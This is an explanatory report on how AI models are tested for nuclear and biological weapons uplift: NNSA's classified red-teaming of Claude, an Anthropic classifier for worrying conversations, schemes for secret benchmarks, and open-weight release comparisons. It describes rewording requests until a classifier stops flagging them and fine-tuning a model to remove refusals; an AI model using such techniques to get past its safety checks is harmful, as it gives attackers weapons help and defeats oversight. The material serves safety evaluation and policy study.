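NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, can grade a model's answers about weapon design because its staff know the secrets and are allowed to discuss them with each other. It began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. The public has not seen what NNSA concluded about the models. The work also produced a filter for spotting suspicious conversations, which Anthropic announced in August 2025.

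### Claude in a top secret environment

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* describes the first stage, a pilot programme due to run until February 2025. NNSA started with Claude 3 Sonnet, and the pilot later expanded to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic used an existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare the models for government use. It believed that nobody had put a frontier model in a top secret environment before.

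Experts at the NNSA questioned Claude, trying to get it to help with nuclear weapons. An alarming answer isn't a legal problem in a secure environment, so a tester can check it against classified documents, tell a colleague that it is right, and choose the next question accordingly. A tester could even give Claude a piece of secret information to see whether it could help a spy with part of a stolen design take the work further, which is a test no private company could write. The public accounts don't describe the questions, so these are things the setting allowed, and the testers may not have done them.

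Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. It made none of the findings public because the work was sensitive. The August 2025 announcement mentions a year of questioning by NNSA staff but gives no results for any model.

### How the classifier was built

After that year, Anthropic and NNSA began work on a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. NNSA used what it had learned from questioning Claude to write a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a security classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it, and they built the classifier from it.

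NNSA and Anthropic then had to check that the classifier worked. NNSA couldn't share classified material and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so Anthropic generated artificial prompts from examples NNSA provided. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes in response, and the two repeated the process.

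The experts labelled requests, which avoids most of the grading problem because an expert can say that a question sounds like weapons work without giving the correct answer. Some information may still leak, since an indicator about an obscure topic would suggest that the topic matters, which is presumably one reason NNSA selected the indicators so carefully. But Anthropic also learns much less from a label than it would from a grade, because the label doesn't show whether Claude's reply would have helped anyone.

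### What does 96% accuracy mean?

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It therefore missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described that 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had marked as harmful, and Axios later corrected it.

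The three figures also reveal roughly how many harmless prompts the test contained. If *h* is the share of harmful prompts and all the errors were misses, then

1 − 0.052*h* = 0.962

which gives *h* ≈ 0.73. Only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless. In a set of 300, that would be about 80, along with 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed about 11.

The classifier raised no false alarms on 80 harmless artificial prompts, but that result can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7%, even if the prompts were a perfect sample of real ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would still get through 80 of them without a mistake about one time in twenty (0.963⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05).

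That matters because very few people who ask Claude about nuclear physics are trying to build a weapon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users have a million harmless conversations on nuclear topics and ten harmful ones. At a 94.8% detection rate, the classifier would catch nine or ten of the harmful ones. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are really harmful |
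|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 37,000 | about 1 in 3,900 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 1 in 106 |
| 0.001% | 10 | about 1 in 2 |

The classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for about half of its alarms to be correct. Demonstrating a rate that low would take around 300,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. A test of 80 artificial prompts is far too small for this, but live traffic might supply enough conversations.

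In live traffic, the classifier raised false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic added a second step, in which another system summarises groups of flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed that these were harmless. Anthropic gave no error rate for the two steps combined. In the middle row of the table, a second step that cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept all the real ones would leave ten false alarms and ten real ones, which a small team could read.

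The 5.2% miss rate is harder to interpret, because someone planning a weapon would need many conversations and the chances of missing each one aren't independent. A person who finds wording that gets past the classifier will use it again. If the chances were independent, the classifier would miss three conversations in a row only about once in 7,000 attempts. The published figures also don't show how well the classifier catches people who are trying to evade it. It did pass one unplanned test, when it flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. At the time, the classifier was experimental and covered only part of Claude's traffic.

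### A secret verdict and a tool to share

Outsiders cannot check the result of NNSA's questioning. Anthropic continued to release models and built a classifier, but a company might do both after either a reassuring verdict or a mildly worrying one. Outsiders would have to take even a published "pass" on trust, because the evidence behind it would stay secret. A pass would also go out of date, since readers could infer little about Claude Mythos 5.1 from whatever NNSA concluded about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025.

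The classifier is easier to judge, at least in part, because Anthropic published its error rates and anyone allowed to use it could measure false alarms on their own harmless conversations without knowing any secrets. But they couldn't independently check that the indicators cover the right topics. The classifier should stay useful longer than an assessment of a particular model, because the indicators describe what people ask for, and someone who wants a bomb needs much the same things whichever model they use.

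### Nuclear testing since 2025

The Department of Energy's web page *AI* states that NNSA leads the testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk for the whole US government, but it doesn't name any developers. The clearest public account of such testing still comes from Anthropic, whose relationship with the government was strained by a dispute over military use of Claude, not by NNSA's tests.

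In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's technology within six months. In a statement to Salem (2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*), NNSA said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology, but didn't say whether safety testing would continue. A test that only one government agency can run is available only while the developer and the government are willing to work together, and this applies to a startup at least as much as to Anthropic.

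Anthropic's system cards have also changed. An earlier one has a single heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The risk chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has headings for chemical and biological weapons, autonomy and alignment, but none for nuclear or radiological weapons. NNSA may have tested these models, but a customer couldn't tell from the headings whether it had.

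Other AI companies work with the weapons laboratories, but not necessarily on safety. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes how Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer to speed up national security research. Scientists who use a model for their own work may well notice what it can do, but that doesn't test whether it would help an enemy. NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon, that lets its scattered sites process Secret Restricted Data together. The announcement lists the system's purposes as product development, simulation, data analysis and support for the government's programme for AI in science. It doesn't mention testing outside models for risk, though the system looks convenient for that.

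A bill introduced in the House on 27 July, U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), known as the ATOMIC Act, would set up a programme for this testing. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026) describes a seven-year programme in which the national laboratories would test advanced AI systems for nuclear risks and the Energy Department would report to Congress every year. Developers would have to give the laboratories secure access and technical information.

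The bill covers only developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. This threshold makes sense if only the most expensive models are dangerous, and it spares university groups paperwork they couldn't handle. But it also excludes the Apertus project, and nearly every other small developer, from the one test they can't get any other way. Reflection AI might be covered, depending on how the law counted its computing deals.

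### What an open-weight developer could do with the classifier

Anthropic's classifier is a separate program that monitors conversations on Anthropic's servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own computer, without that monitoring. A developer could publish a classifier alongside the weights, but anyone with bad intentions would leave it switched off. They could also reword requests until the classifier stopped flagging them, then try the same wording on companies that rely on it.

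An open developer could still use such a tool before release, for example to screen the most worrying documents out of the training data. False alarms would do very little harm, because removing a few thousand harmless documents about reactors would hardly affect a model trained on billions. Misses are more serious, because if a collection contained 10,000 worrying documents and the 5.2% miss rate held, about 520 would get through, and a model might learn most of the same content from those.

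The rate might not hold for technical reports, because Anthropic built the classifier for conversations. Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), on AI and nuclear security, calls data filtering promising but its effectiveness an open question. Filtering also can't stop someone from training the model further on the missing documents, as happened with the human viruses left out of Evo 2's training data.

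The classifier's other use is to sort the model's answers during testing. A team could ask its model a few thousand nuclear questions and use the classifier to flag the answers that only two or three people should see. The team could also compare the number of flagged answers with the number for open models that are already publicly available.

This count does not measure uplift. The classifier responds to a conversation's topic, so it would probably flag confident nonsense about weapon design and might miss a correct answer to an innocent-looking question. A developer could use the count to compare how freely its model and rival models discuss bombs, but not how much accurate information they can provide.

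Getting the tool may be the hardest part. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement it, but Anthropic offered it only to "other leading AI companies". Anthropic said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, which Axios notes it founded with Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. It also expects companies to build their safeguards in partnership with NNSA. A volunteer project has no obvious way to join that arrangement. It could write its own indicators from public sources and train a classifier on them, but it would have nobody to tell it which indicators were wrong.

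### Does nuclear uplift matter?

People who doubt the value of this work have a good case. The United States built its first atomic bombs in 1945, and textbooks have covered the basic physics for decades. Terrorist groups lack plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and a chatbot can't supply either. After a year of research with nuclear security experts, the Frontier Model Forum agrees that the main obstacle is access to high-quality material, not dangerous knowledge. It suggests that testing the defences of nuclear sites may be a better use of effort than testing AI models. The Forum's members have an interest in that conclusion because it would shift work from them to others, but the argument about material doesn't depend on who makes it.

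States can sometimes get the material, but a state that can enrich uranium already employs physicists and engineers, so its programme would be unlikely to depend on Claude.

It is also unclear what the secret test measures. Claude's training data presumably contained no classified weapon designs, so it would be unsurprising if Claude couldn't reproduce them. If NNSA's testers found nothing, the result might only confirm that Anthropic doesn't have any nuclear secrets.

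Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb is the best reply to this last point, because he wrote it without access to any secrets. A language model has been trained on far more text than he had read. If it combined public facts in the same way, the developer's engineers would see a plausible paragraph of physics, and only someone with a clearance would know that it was correct and secret. The model might therefore pass the test, so a failure would be of some use, provided the testers had tried hard enough to draw out what it could do. A success would be very informative, because the model must have either worked out the answer or found it somewhere it shouldn't have been.

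This reply shows that cleared testers can find something that others can't, but not that what they find would lead to a bomb. A correct design is still useless to a group without material. The worry is greatest for a country that has the material, or could soon get it, but has few experienced designers. That is close to Judge Warren's worry about Morland's article. The case is narrow, but its consequences would be very bad. It seems a good enough reason to have NNSA test the strongest models, but a weak reason to demand the same test of a model that is clearly behind several others that anyone can already download.

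This argument doesn't apply to radiological weapons, because scattering radioactive material doesn't require a weapon design. Secrecy has little to do with these weapons, though it gets most of the attention in nuclear testing. They were the only kind for which Amazon's trial found material uplift.

### Nuclear tests based on public information

The Frontier Model Forum has tried to get around secrecy by asking about a different stage of the attack. In 2025 it held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research centre, that excluded weapon design. The experts concentrated on the theft of material usable in a bomb and on sabotage that releases a lot of radiation. The amounts involved in a theft are small, and the strictest international category of protection starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least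 20%.

Nuclear sites rely on several independent layers of protection, so an intruder who gets past one still faces the others. They also rely on outsiders not knowing the details. Operators have long published much about safety and daily operations, which did little harm when a person had to request and read each document. A model can collect hundreds of these documents and infer details of a building's layout, its suppliers or its guards. The experts also worried that AI could help plan an attack that gets past several layers of security, or write messages that deceive staff.

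This is another version of the argument about combining public facts, applied to buildings instead of bombs. It better fits the evidence on what stops attackers, because if material is the main obstacle, help with stealing it matters more than help with physics.

Details of how real nuclear sites protect themselves are often sensitive or classified, depending on the country, so a tester who asked a model to find the weak point in a real plant would again have trouble checking the answer. The skills involved aren't specifically nuclear either, so a model that is good at planning a break-in at a reactor would probably be good at planning one at a chemical works. The Frontier Model Forum wants to design tests that use no sensitive information, but its January 2026 update lists this as future work. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* says the Forum will publish material only after experts have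 reviewed it, because describing these threats could help someone carry them out.

Developers have reported little so far. Amazon found no material uplift in its smuggling scenario, and hired specialists could grade that scenario without security clearances. Reflection measured only refusals, and the Apertus team left nuclear weapons out.

A small developer could go a little further by inventing a nuclear site. Someone with experience of plant security would write realistic public documents about the imaginary facility and a private description of its defences. The test would measure how much of the private description a model could work out from the public documents. The answers would be easy to check because the writer invented them, and no real site would be at risk. The writer would need skill, because a model could score well simply because the clues were too obvious. Even a well-made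 test would measure only the ability to draw inferences, and couldn't show whether the documents that real plants have already put online reveal anything that matters.

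## Can a secret test be run without revealing the test or the model?

A test about an invented nuclear site needs no secret information, but some tests are useful only because their questions or answers are secret. The test's owner doesn't want the developer to see it, and the developer may not want the owner to have a copy of an unreleased model. Both also need a result they can trust. Usually one side has to give way. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the choice as either the tester handing over the questions or the company handing over the model's weights.

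Companies often promise not to record an outside tester's questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) warns that questions can still get into training data by accident, and cites strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. Leaked virology questions spoil the test, and leaked questions about weapon design may also reveal some secret information.

### Carrying the model into a secure facility

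In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. By August the laboratory was running o3 on a classified network, according to its own announcement (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The laboratory wanted the model for research, not safety testing, but testers could use the same arrangement.

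This method protects the test better than any other, because the questions, the answers and the testers' discussions all stay inside the building. The developer has to trust the facility with a copy of its weights and learns only what officials decide to tell it. NNSA has already questioned Claude about nuclear weapons in a top secret environment. NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses CAISI, says its agreements with developers support testing in classified environments. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards for national security tests.

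The method needs secure rooms, cleared staff and computers that nobody can use for unclassified work. When Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer onto the classified network, several scientific projects lost access to it. A 70-billion-parameter model needs a much smaller machine, but that machine would still have to be inside the secure facility.

### Publishing the answers as hashes

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed a way to publish a test without publishing its answers. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. Websites store passwords this way so they can check a password without keeping a copy of it.

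In Bricman's scheme, several experts write questions and hash their own answers. An organiser sends each expert the other experts' questions, and the expert answers those and hashes the answers too. The organiser drops any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree, then publishes the remaining questions in plain text with the hashed answers. A developer can put the questions to its model, hash the model's answers and count the matches. The developer doesn't have to share its model, and the organiser sees only hashes of the experts' answers.

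The scheme works only if the answers are hard to guess. A question in SecureBio's multiple-response format, with ten statements to choose from, has only 1,023 possible answers. If the scheme uses an ordinary hash function, an attacker with a laptop can hash all of them in a fraction of a second and see which one matches the published string.

Bricman's defence is a deliberately slow hash function. With the settings he suggests, one processor core manages about one hash a minute, so trying all 1,023 answers takes about 17 hours. A rented core costs about five cents an hour, so an attacker could still recover the answers to 300 such questions for only about $250. An honest developer would pay about 25 cents to check one answer to each question. Making the function 100 times slower raises these costs to $25,000 and $25, but the attacker still pays only 1,023 times as much as the honest developer.

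Longer answers do change that ratio. With twenty statements there are more than a million possible answers, and one processor core would need about two years per question to try them all. But a model has to get all twenty statements right to produce a match. At the same accuracy per statement, an expert who scores 22% on questions with five statements would score about 0.2% on questions with twenty, and a model that scores 61% would fall to about 14%. A low score would then be weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, so the test would be useless for ruling out danger.

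An attacker can guess a written answer, such as the name of a chemical, by working through a list of known chemicals rather than every possible string of letters. Trying 10,000 names would take one core about a week. A language model can shorten the search by putting the most likely names first. If the right one is among its first hundred guesses, the search takes less than two hours. Written answers also have to match exactly, so a correct answer with different spelling counts as wrong, and the test can't ask open-ended questions, such as why a cell culture died.

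Bricman also salts each answer, mixing in the text of its question before hashing. This stops attackers from preparing one table of hashes that works on every question, but it doesn't slow an attack on a single question. He argues that the aim is only to make guessing less attractive than other ways of getting the information, and that someone whose model finds the answer in a few guesses already had much of the knowledge.

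That defence is reasonable for most biology, but it fails for nuclear secrets because outsiders lack a way to confirm their guesses. A retired weapons physicist can't legally confirm a number, but anyone could check as many guesses as they liked against a published hash of it.

The questions themselves stay public and may draw attention to dangerous subjects. Bricman suggests hiding the sensitive questions among harmless ones, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If a tenth of the questions are sensitive, a model could score 90% while missing all the sensitive ones, or 10% by getting only those right. Outsiders also can't tell whether a developer has reported its score honestly. *Hashmarks* describes a design but doesn't test it on real weapons questions.

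### What a score gives away

Bricman explains that answers can also leak when the test owner keeps them private, marks each developer's submission and returns only the total. An attacker submits a set of answers, changes one and submits again. If the total falls, the old answer was right. With four options per question, two extra submissions are enough to find any correct answer, so about 200 would reveal all the answers to a 100-question test. The owner can prevent this by limiting each developer to a few attempts, or by reporting only whether the score passed a threshold.

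Even a single accurate score helps an attacker. If the questions are public and an open-weight model is known to get 95% of them right, anyone can download it and produce an answer key that is 95% correct. Keeping the questions private makes this harder, but attackers can still use a high score to choose which model to download.

### Meeting inside a sealed processor

A secure enclave can run the test on the model without letting either side look inside. The processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the company that owns the machine can't read it. The processor also produces an attestation, which is a hash of the software running in the enclave, signed with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. Anyone who knows the expected hash can check that the enclave is running the agreed program.

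Trask and colleagues describe how a test works in practice:

1. One side rents the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no view of what is inside.
2. Both sides check the attestation before they send anything.
3. The developer uploads its model and the tester uploads the questions, both encrypted. Each side also uploads the code needed to run its part.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out trade secrets, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
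5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this purpose, tried an early version with the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the computation took 71 seconds of that. Nothing in the pilot was secret, since the model was GPT-2, which is public, and the test was five rows from a public set of biology questions.

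In 2026, AVERI, a research institute that audits AI systems, ran the first test with real secrets on both sides. It tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused prompts from the industry group MLCommons. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that AVERI couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses. Some of the prompts concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, so enclaves have now handled private material on these weapons. But those prompts, like others on subjects such as hate speech and self-harm, were meant to draw out harmful answers. They weren't an expert test of uplift, and none of the material was classified.

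AVERI also had to trust Google more than the method is supposed to require. An enclave is secure if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't work together against its users, but here the cloud company was also the developer. Google's services signed and verified the attestation. Google couldn't rewrite all of the model's code using open-source parts in the time available, so AVERI accepted some code that it couldn't inspect.

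Someone with physical access to the machine can also defeat its protections. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers put a device between the processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with those keys can run a job on an unprotected machine and make it look protected. The researchers broke both Intel's and AMD's technology, and the Gemini test relied on Intel's. A neutral host would be safer than either party's own data centre.

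Using several manufacturers' enclaves only partly solves the problem. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, note that repeating a test on different hardware makes the result more trustworthy, because readers can choose which attestation to believe. Repeating the test also makes the secrets less safe, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

Costs depend on the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter model in an enclave without a graphics chip for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. In that enclave, 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $17 and take nearly two days. Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, which slow the work by less than 5%, so legal agreements and code review are now the main expense. Developing the software is also expensive. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined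 Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a grant of $10.9 million over two years.

Model size is a harder limit for now. The Gemini test used one Nvidia H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A 70-billion-parameter model in the usual 16-bit format takes up 140 gigabytes, so it would have to be compressed, and Beam is about seven times larger than that model. Compression can make a model look less capable, so a low score from a compressed model is weaker evidence of safety. Schnabl and colleagues' model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test when compressed in the enclave and 58.9% when uncompressed on a graphics chip, although a difference in how much text it could handle at once also contributed.

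An enclave also doesn't change the rules on classified information, which must stay on approved computers. In March 2026 CAISSI, then called CAISI, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) lists national security among the reasons a benchmark might have to stay confidential, but it describes planned research, not a working method for testing models on secret questions.

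### Unclassified stand-in questions

The owner of a secret test can also write a second test that needs the same skills but contains no secrets. For example, it might ask for a calculation about a civilian reactor that is similar to one used in weapon design. Anyone could run this test and mark the answers. WMDP, the public benchmark that Reflection used for chemistry, uses this approach for hazardous knowledge. NNSA did something related when it wrote its list of warning signs at a classification level that let Anthropic use the list.

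Running a stand-in test costs almost nothing, but somebody with access to the secrets has to choose its questions, and that choice can reveal which skills matter. The secret test's owner also has to show that the stand-in works. The owner could run both tests on a dozen open-weight models inside a secure facility and check whether they rank the models in the same order. If they do, the owner could publish the stand-in and say that it tracks the secret test, without revealing any secret question.

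That relationship may not always hold. Models that are generally better at physics will probably do better on both tests, so the rankings might agree even if the stand-in misses the specific knowledge that makes a model dangerous. The stand-in would also overstate the danger if developers trained on public questions, and it might miss an improvement in safety if they removed weapons documents from the training data but kept the civilian physics. Like other unclassified physics questions, it is mainly useful for ruling out weak models.

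### What open-weight developers don't have to hide

Much of this setup is meant to protect the model, which matters less when the developer plans to release the weights. Trask and colleagues call private testing of open-weight models "trivial", because the tester can download the weights and run everything on its own computers. The tester then doesn't need an enclave and avoids its size limits. It can also retrain the model to remove refusals or add knowledge, as an attacker would, without the developer's approval for each step.

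A developer that plans to publish its model's weights still has to protect them until release, because a leak would amount to releasing an untested model. But it can accept arrangements that OpenAI or Google would refuse, such as sending the weights on a drive to the test's owner a month before release. Its code will soon be public too, so it has little to redact.

The developer can also prove which model the owner tested. If the owner publishes a hash of the weights with the score, anyone who downloads the model can hash the file and check that it matches. Users of a closed model can't hash the weights themselves, so they need something like Schnabl and colleagues' more complicated system, which attaches an attestation to each answer to show that it came from the tested model. The developer still has to trust the owner to report the score correctly, unless they use an enclave for that too.

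### Who writes the questions and explains the score?

None of these methods reduces the need for specialists, and hashing increases it, because several experts have to independently reach the same answer to each question. An enclave can keep a test secret, but experts have to judge whether the questions are any good. AVERI's staff still had to decrypt and judge Gemini's responses.

A developer without a security clearance may also be unable to find out why its model failed a classified test. Suppose a government laboratory tests a startup's model on classified questions and reports only that the model failed. The startup can cancel the release, but to fix the model, it needs to know what to remove from the training data. A virologist could explain in general terms what a model got right on a private biology test, but a weapons physicist with a clearance may not be allowed to say even that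 much about a classified one.

The startup could try to find out why its model failed by removing documents on one subject at a time and asking for a new test after each change. If the model then passed, the startup could probably tell which subject the secret questions covered. The laboratory would therefore have to limit retests, and the startup might run out of them before it found the problem.

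## Can a small developer do without an expert test?

A startup that can't find out why its model failed a secret test may have two alternatives to an expert's verdict. It could show that its model is no more capable than models anyone can already download, in which case releasing it would add little danger, however dangerous those other models are. It could also keep hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns what an expert would have tested.

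### If a better model is already public

Suppose a university wants to release a model with less knowledge of virology than one DeepSeek has already published. An attacker who wants help with viruses will download DeepSeek's model. Cancelling the university's release would not hinder that attacker, but it would take a model away from researchers and from hospitals that have to keep patient data on their own computers. Nobody can recall an open release, which is usually an objection to releasing a model, but here it supports the university's case because DeepSeek's model will also remain available.

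The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and only simplified tests for open models well behind them.

Comparing two models also takes much less expertise than judging one alone, and a flaw in the test will often affect both similarly. The open models already available are strong. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, which have public weights, are among the models that beat the median biologist on every task in *ABC-Bench*.

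### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI made the most careful public comparison of this kind before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model. They assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars who could retrain an existing model but couldn't build one as good from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable, and trained it further to be as good as possible at biology. They did the same for hacking.

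Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that rarely refuses. In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. On most of the tests, some other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

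Outside experts did much of the work behind these comparisons. SecureBio ran four of its tests and found that the modified model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a web browser. For a new troubleshooting test, biologists with doctorates wrote up laboratory procedures that they had used and that weren't online. Twelve other biologists then took the test to provide a human baseline.

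OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them and overestimated how much risk gpt-oss added by comparison. This strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little. But OpenAI's biology training data was fairly small, and an attacker with better data might have got more out of gpt-oss.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. By showing that gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, OpenAI could reuse that judgement. A startup that compares its model only with other open models, such as DeepSeek's, can't do the same unless someone has judged those models against a similar threshold.

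A small developer could copy part of this study by removing its own model's refusals, as the Apertus team did. Training a model to be as dangerous as possible is harder because it requires assembling biology data. Wallace and colleagues think some of their own datasets took more expertise than a novice has.

### "Similarly safe" models in the EU's code

The European Union has adopted a version of the comparison argument in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary and meant for developers whose models pose what the EU's AI Act calls systemic risk. Many small developers' models probably fall outside it. A developer that signs the code must normally have independent external testers check its model for risks that include CBRN weapons. It can skip the external tests if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

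To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of nothing else that would make it materially riskier. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk, but must leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

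The reference model must either have gone through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. An older model can qualify even if no expert tested it, as long as nobody has good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A company can easily use one of its own earlier models. To use a competitor's, it needs all the information a full assessment would require, including the weights. Downloading the weights may not be enough, so a startup releasing its first model could find this exemption hard to use.

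If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or carry out the assessment it skipped. That is reasonable for a model on a company's own servers, but if the weights are open, a bad result after six months would come too late.

### Many small steps

Reflection rated Beam by comparing it with other open models. Such a comparison can show only that a release adds little risk to what already exists. If no expert has tested the other models either, all of them could be dangerous. The developer might then be right that its release makes little difference, but it couldn't honestly tell the public that the model is safe.

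The argument also allows risk to build up. Suppose a developer may release any model that scores up to three points higher than the best open model. After ten such releases, the best open model could score thirty points higher than at the start, even though every developer followed the rule. On SecureBio's test about dangerous pathogens, thirty points is the difference between the human experts' 31% and Beam's 61%. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level this way without any clear jump, so they say developers should also consider absolute risk.

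Statistical noise makes the allowed steps larger. A developer may say that its model is "not significantly better" than a rival, but on a short test that covers quite large differences. If two models score around 50% on a test with *n* questions, and their answers are independent, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level only if it is larger than about

1.96 × √(0.5 / *n*)

On a test with 322 questions, the size of the original VCT, two models' scores must differ by 7.7 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Detecting a three-point difference would take over 2,100 questions. Developers can detect smaller differences by comparing the models question by question or asking each question several times, but a rule that permits any statistically insignificant increase is still too lenient.

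The EU's code partly prevents this build-up, because a newer model can become a reference only after a full risk assessment. But the code doesn't specify whether an assessment without outside testing counts as full. If it does, developers could still use each new model as the reference for the next.

Models with equal scores can also differ in how dangerous they are. A 7-billion-parameter model that matches a 500-billion-parameter one adds risk, because far more people have the hardware to run it. This matters for small developers, who often release small models. A new model may also answer questions that an older one with the same score gets wrong, so someone who uses both can get help with more steps than either model could help with alone.

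One way to stop the build-up is to compare every new model with the same old one. If everyone used DeepSeek R1-0528, ten steps of three points would show up as a gain of thirty. But this comparison wouldn't measure what a release adds to the models already available. A model could be far better than R1-0528 and still worse than a dozen others that anyone can download, in which case blocking it would achieve very little.

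A better solution is for experts to test the leading open model from time to time, much as METR proposes for shared laboratory trials. Developers would then measure gains from the last model that experts had tested, so the three-point allowance would apply to the total gain across all later releases. A developer could rely on the experts' verdict unless its model exceeded the allowance, in which case the model would need its own expert test. Experts would therefore run one test for each large advance instead of one for each release. They might find that the leading open model is already dangerous, when it is too late to withdraw it, but other developers would at least know not to release anything stronger.

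### Keeping the knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep its model from learning about dangerous subjects. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that language models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text. Safety training comes later and mostly suppresses that knowledge, so further training can easily undo it. A model trained without hazardous text has much less dangerous knowledge to recover.

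The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model received all the text. For the others, software flagged documents containing at least two entries from a list of terms linked to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the final stage and kept about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

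O'Brien and colleagues used the biology part of WMDP, the public benchmark whose chemistry part Reflection used on Beam, to measure what the models knew. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did about as well as chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They showed no loss of ability outside biology.

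The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred training steps, but the filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which can accidentally undo other safeguards, didn't bring the knowledge back.

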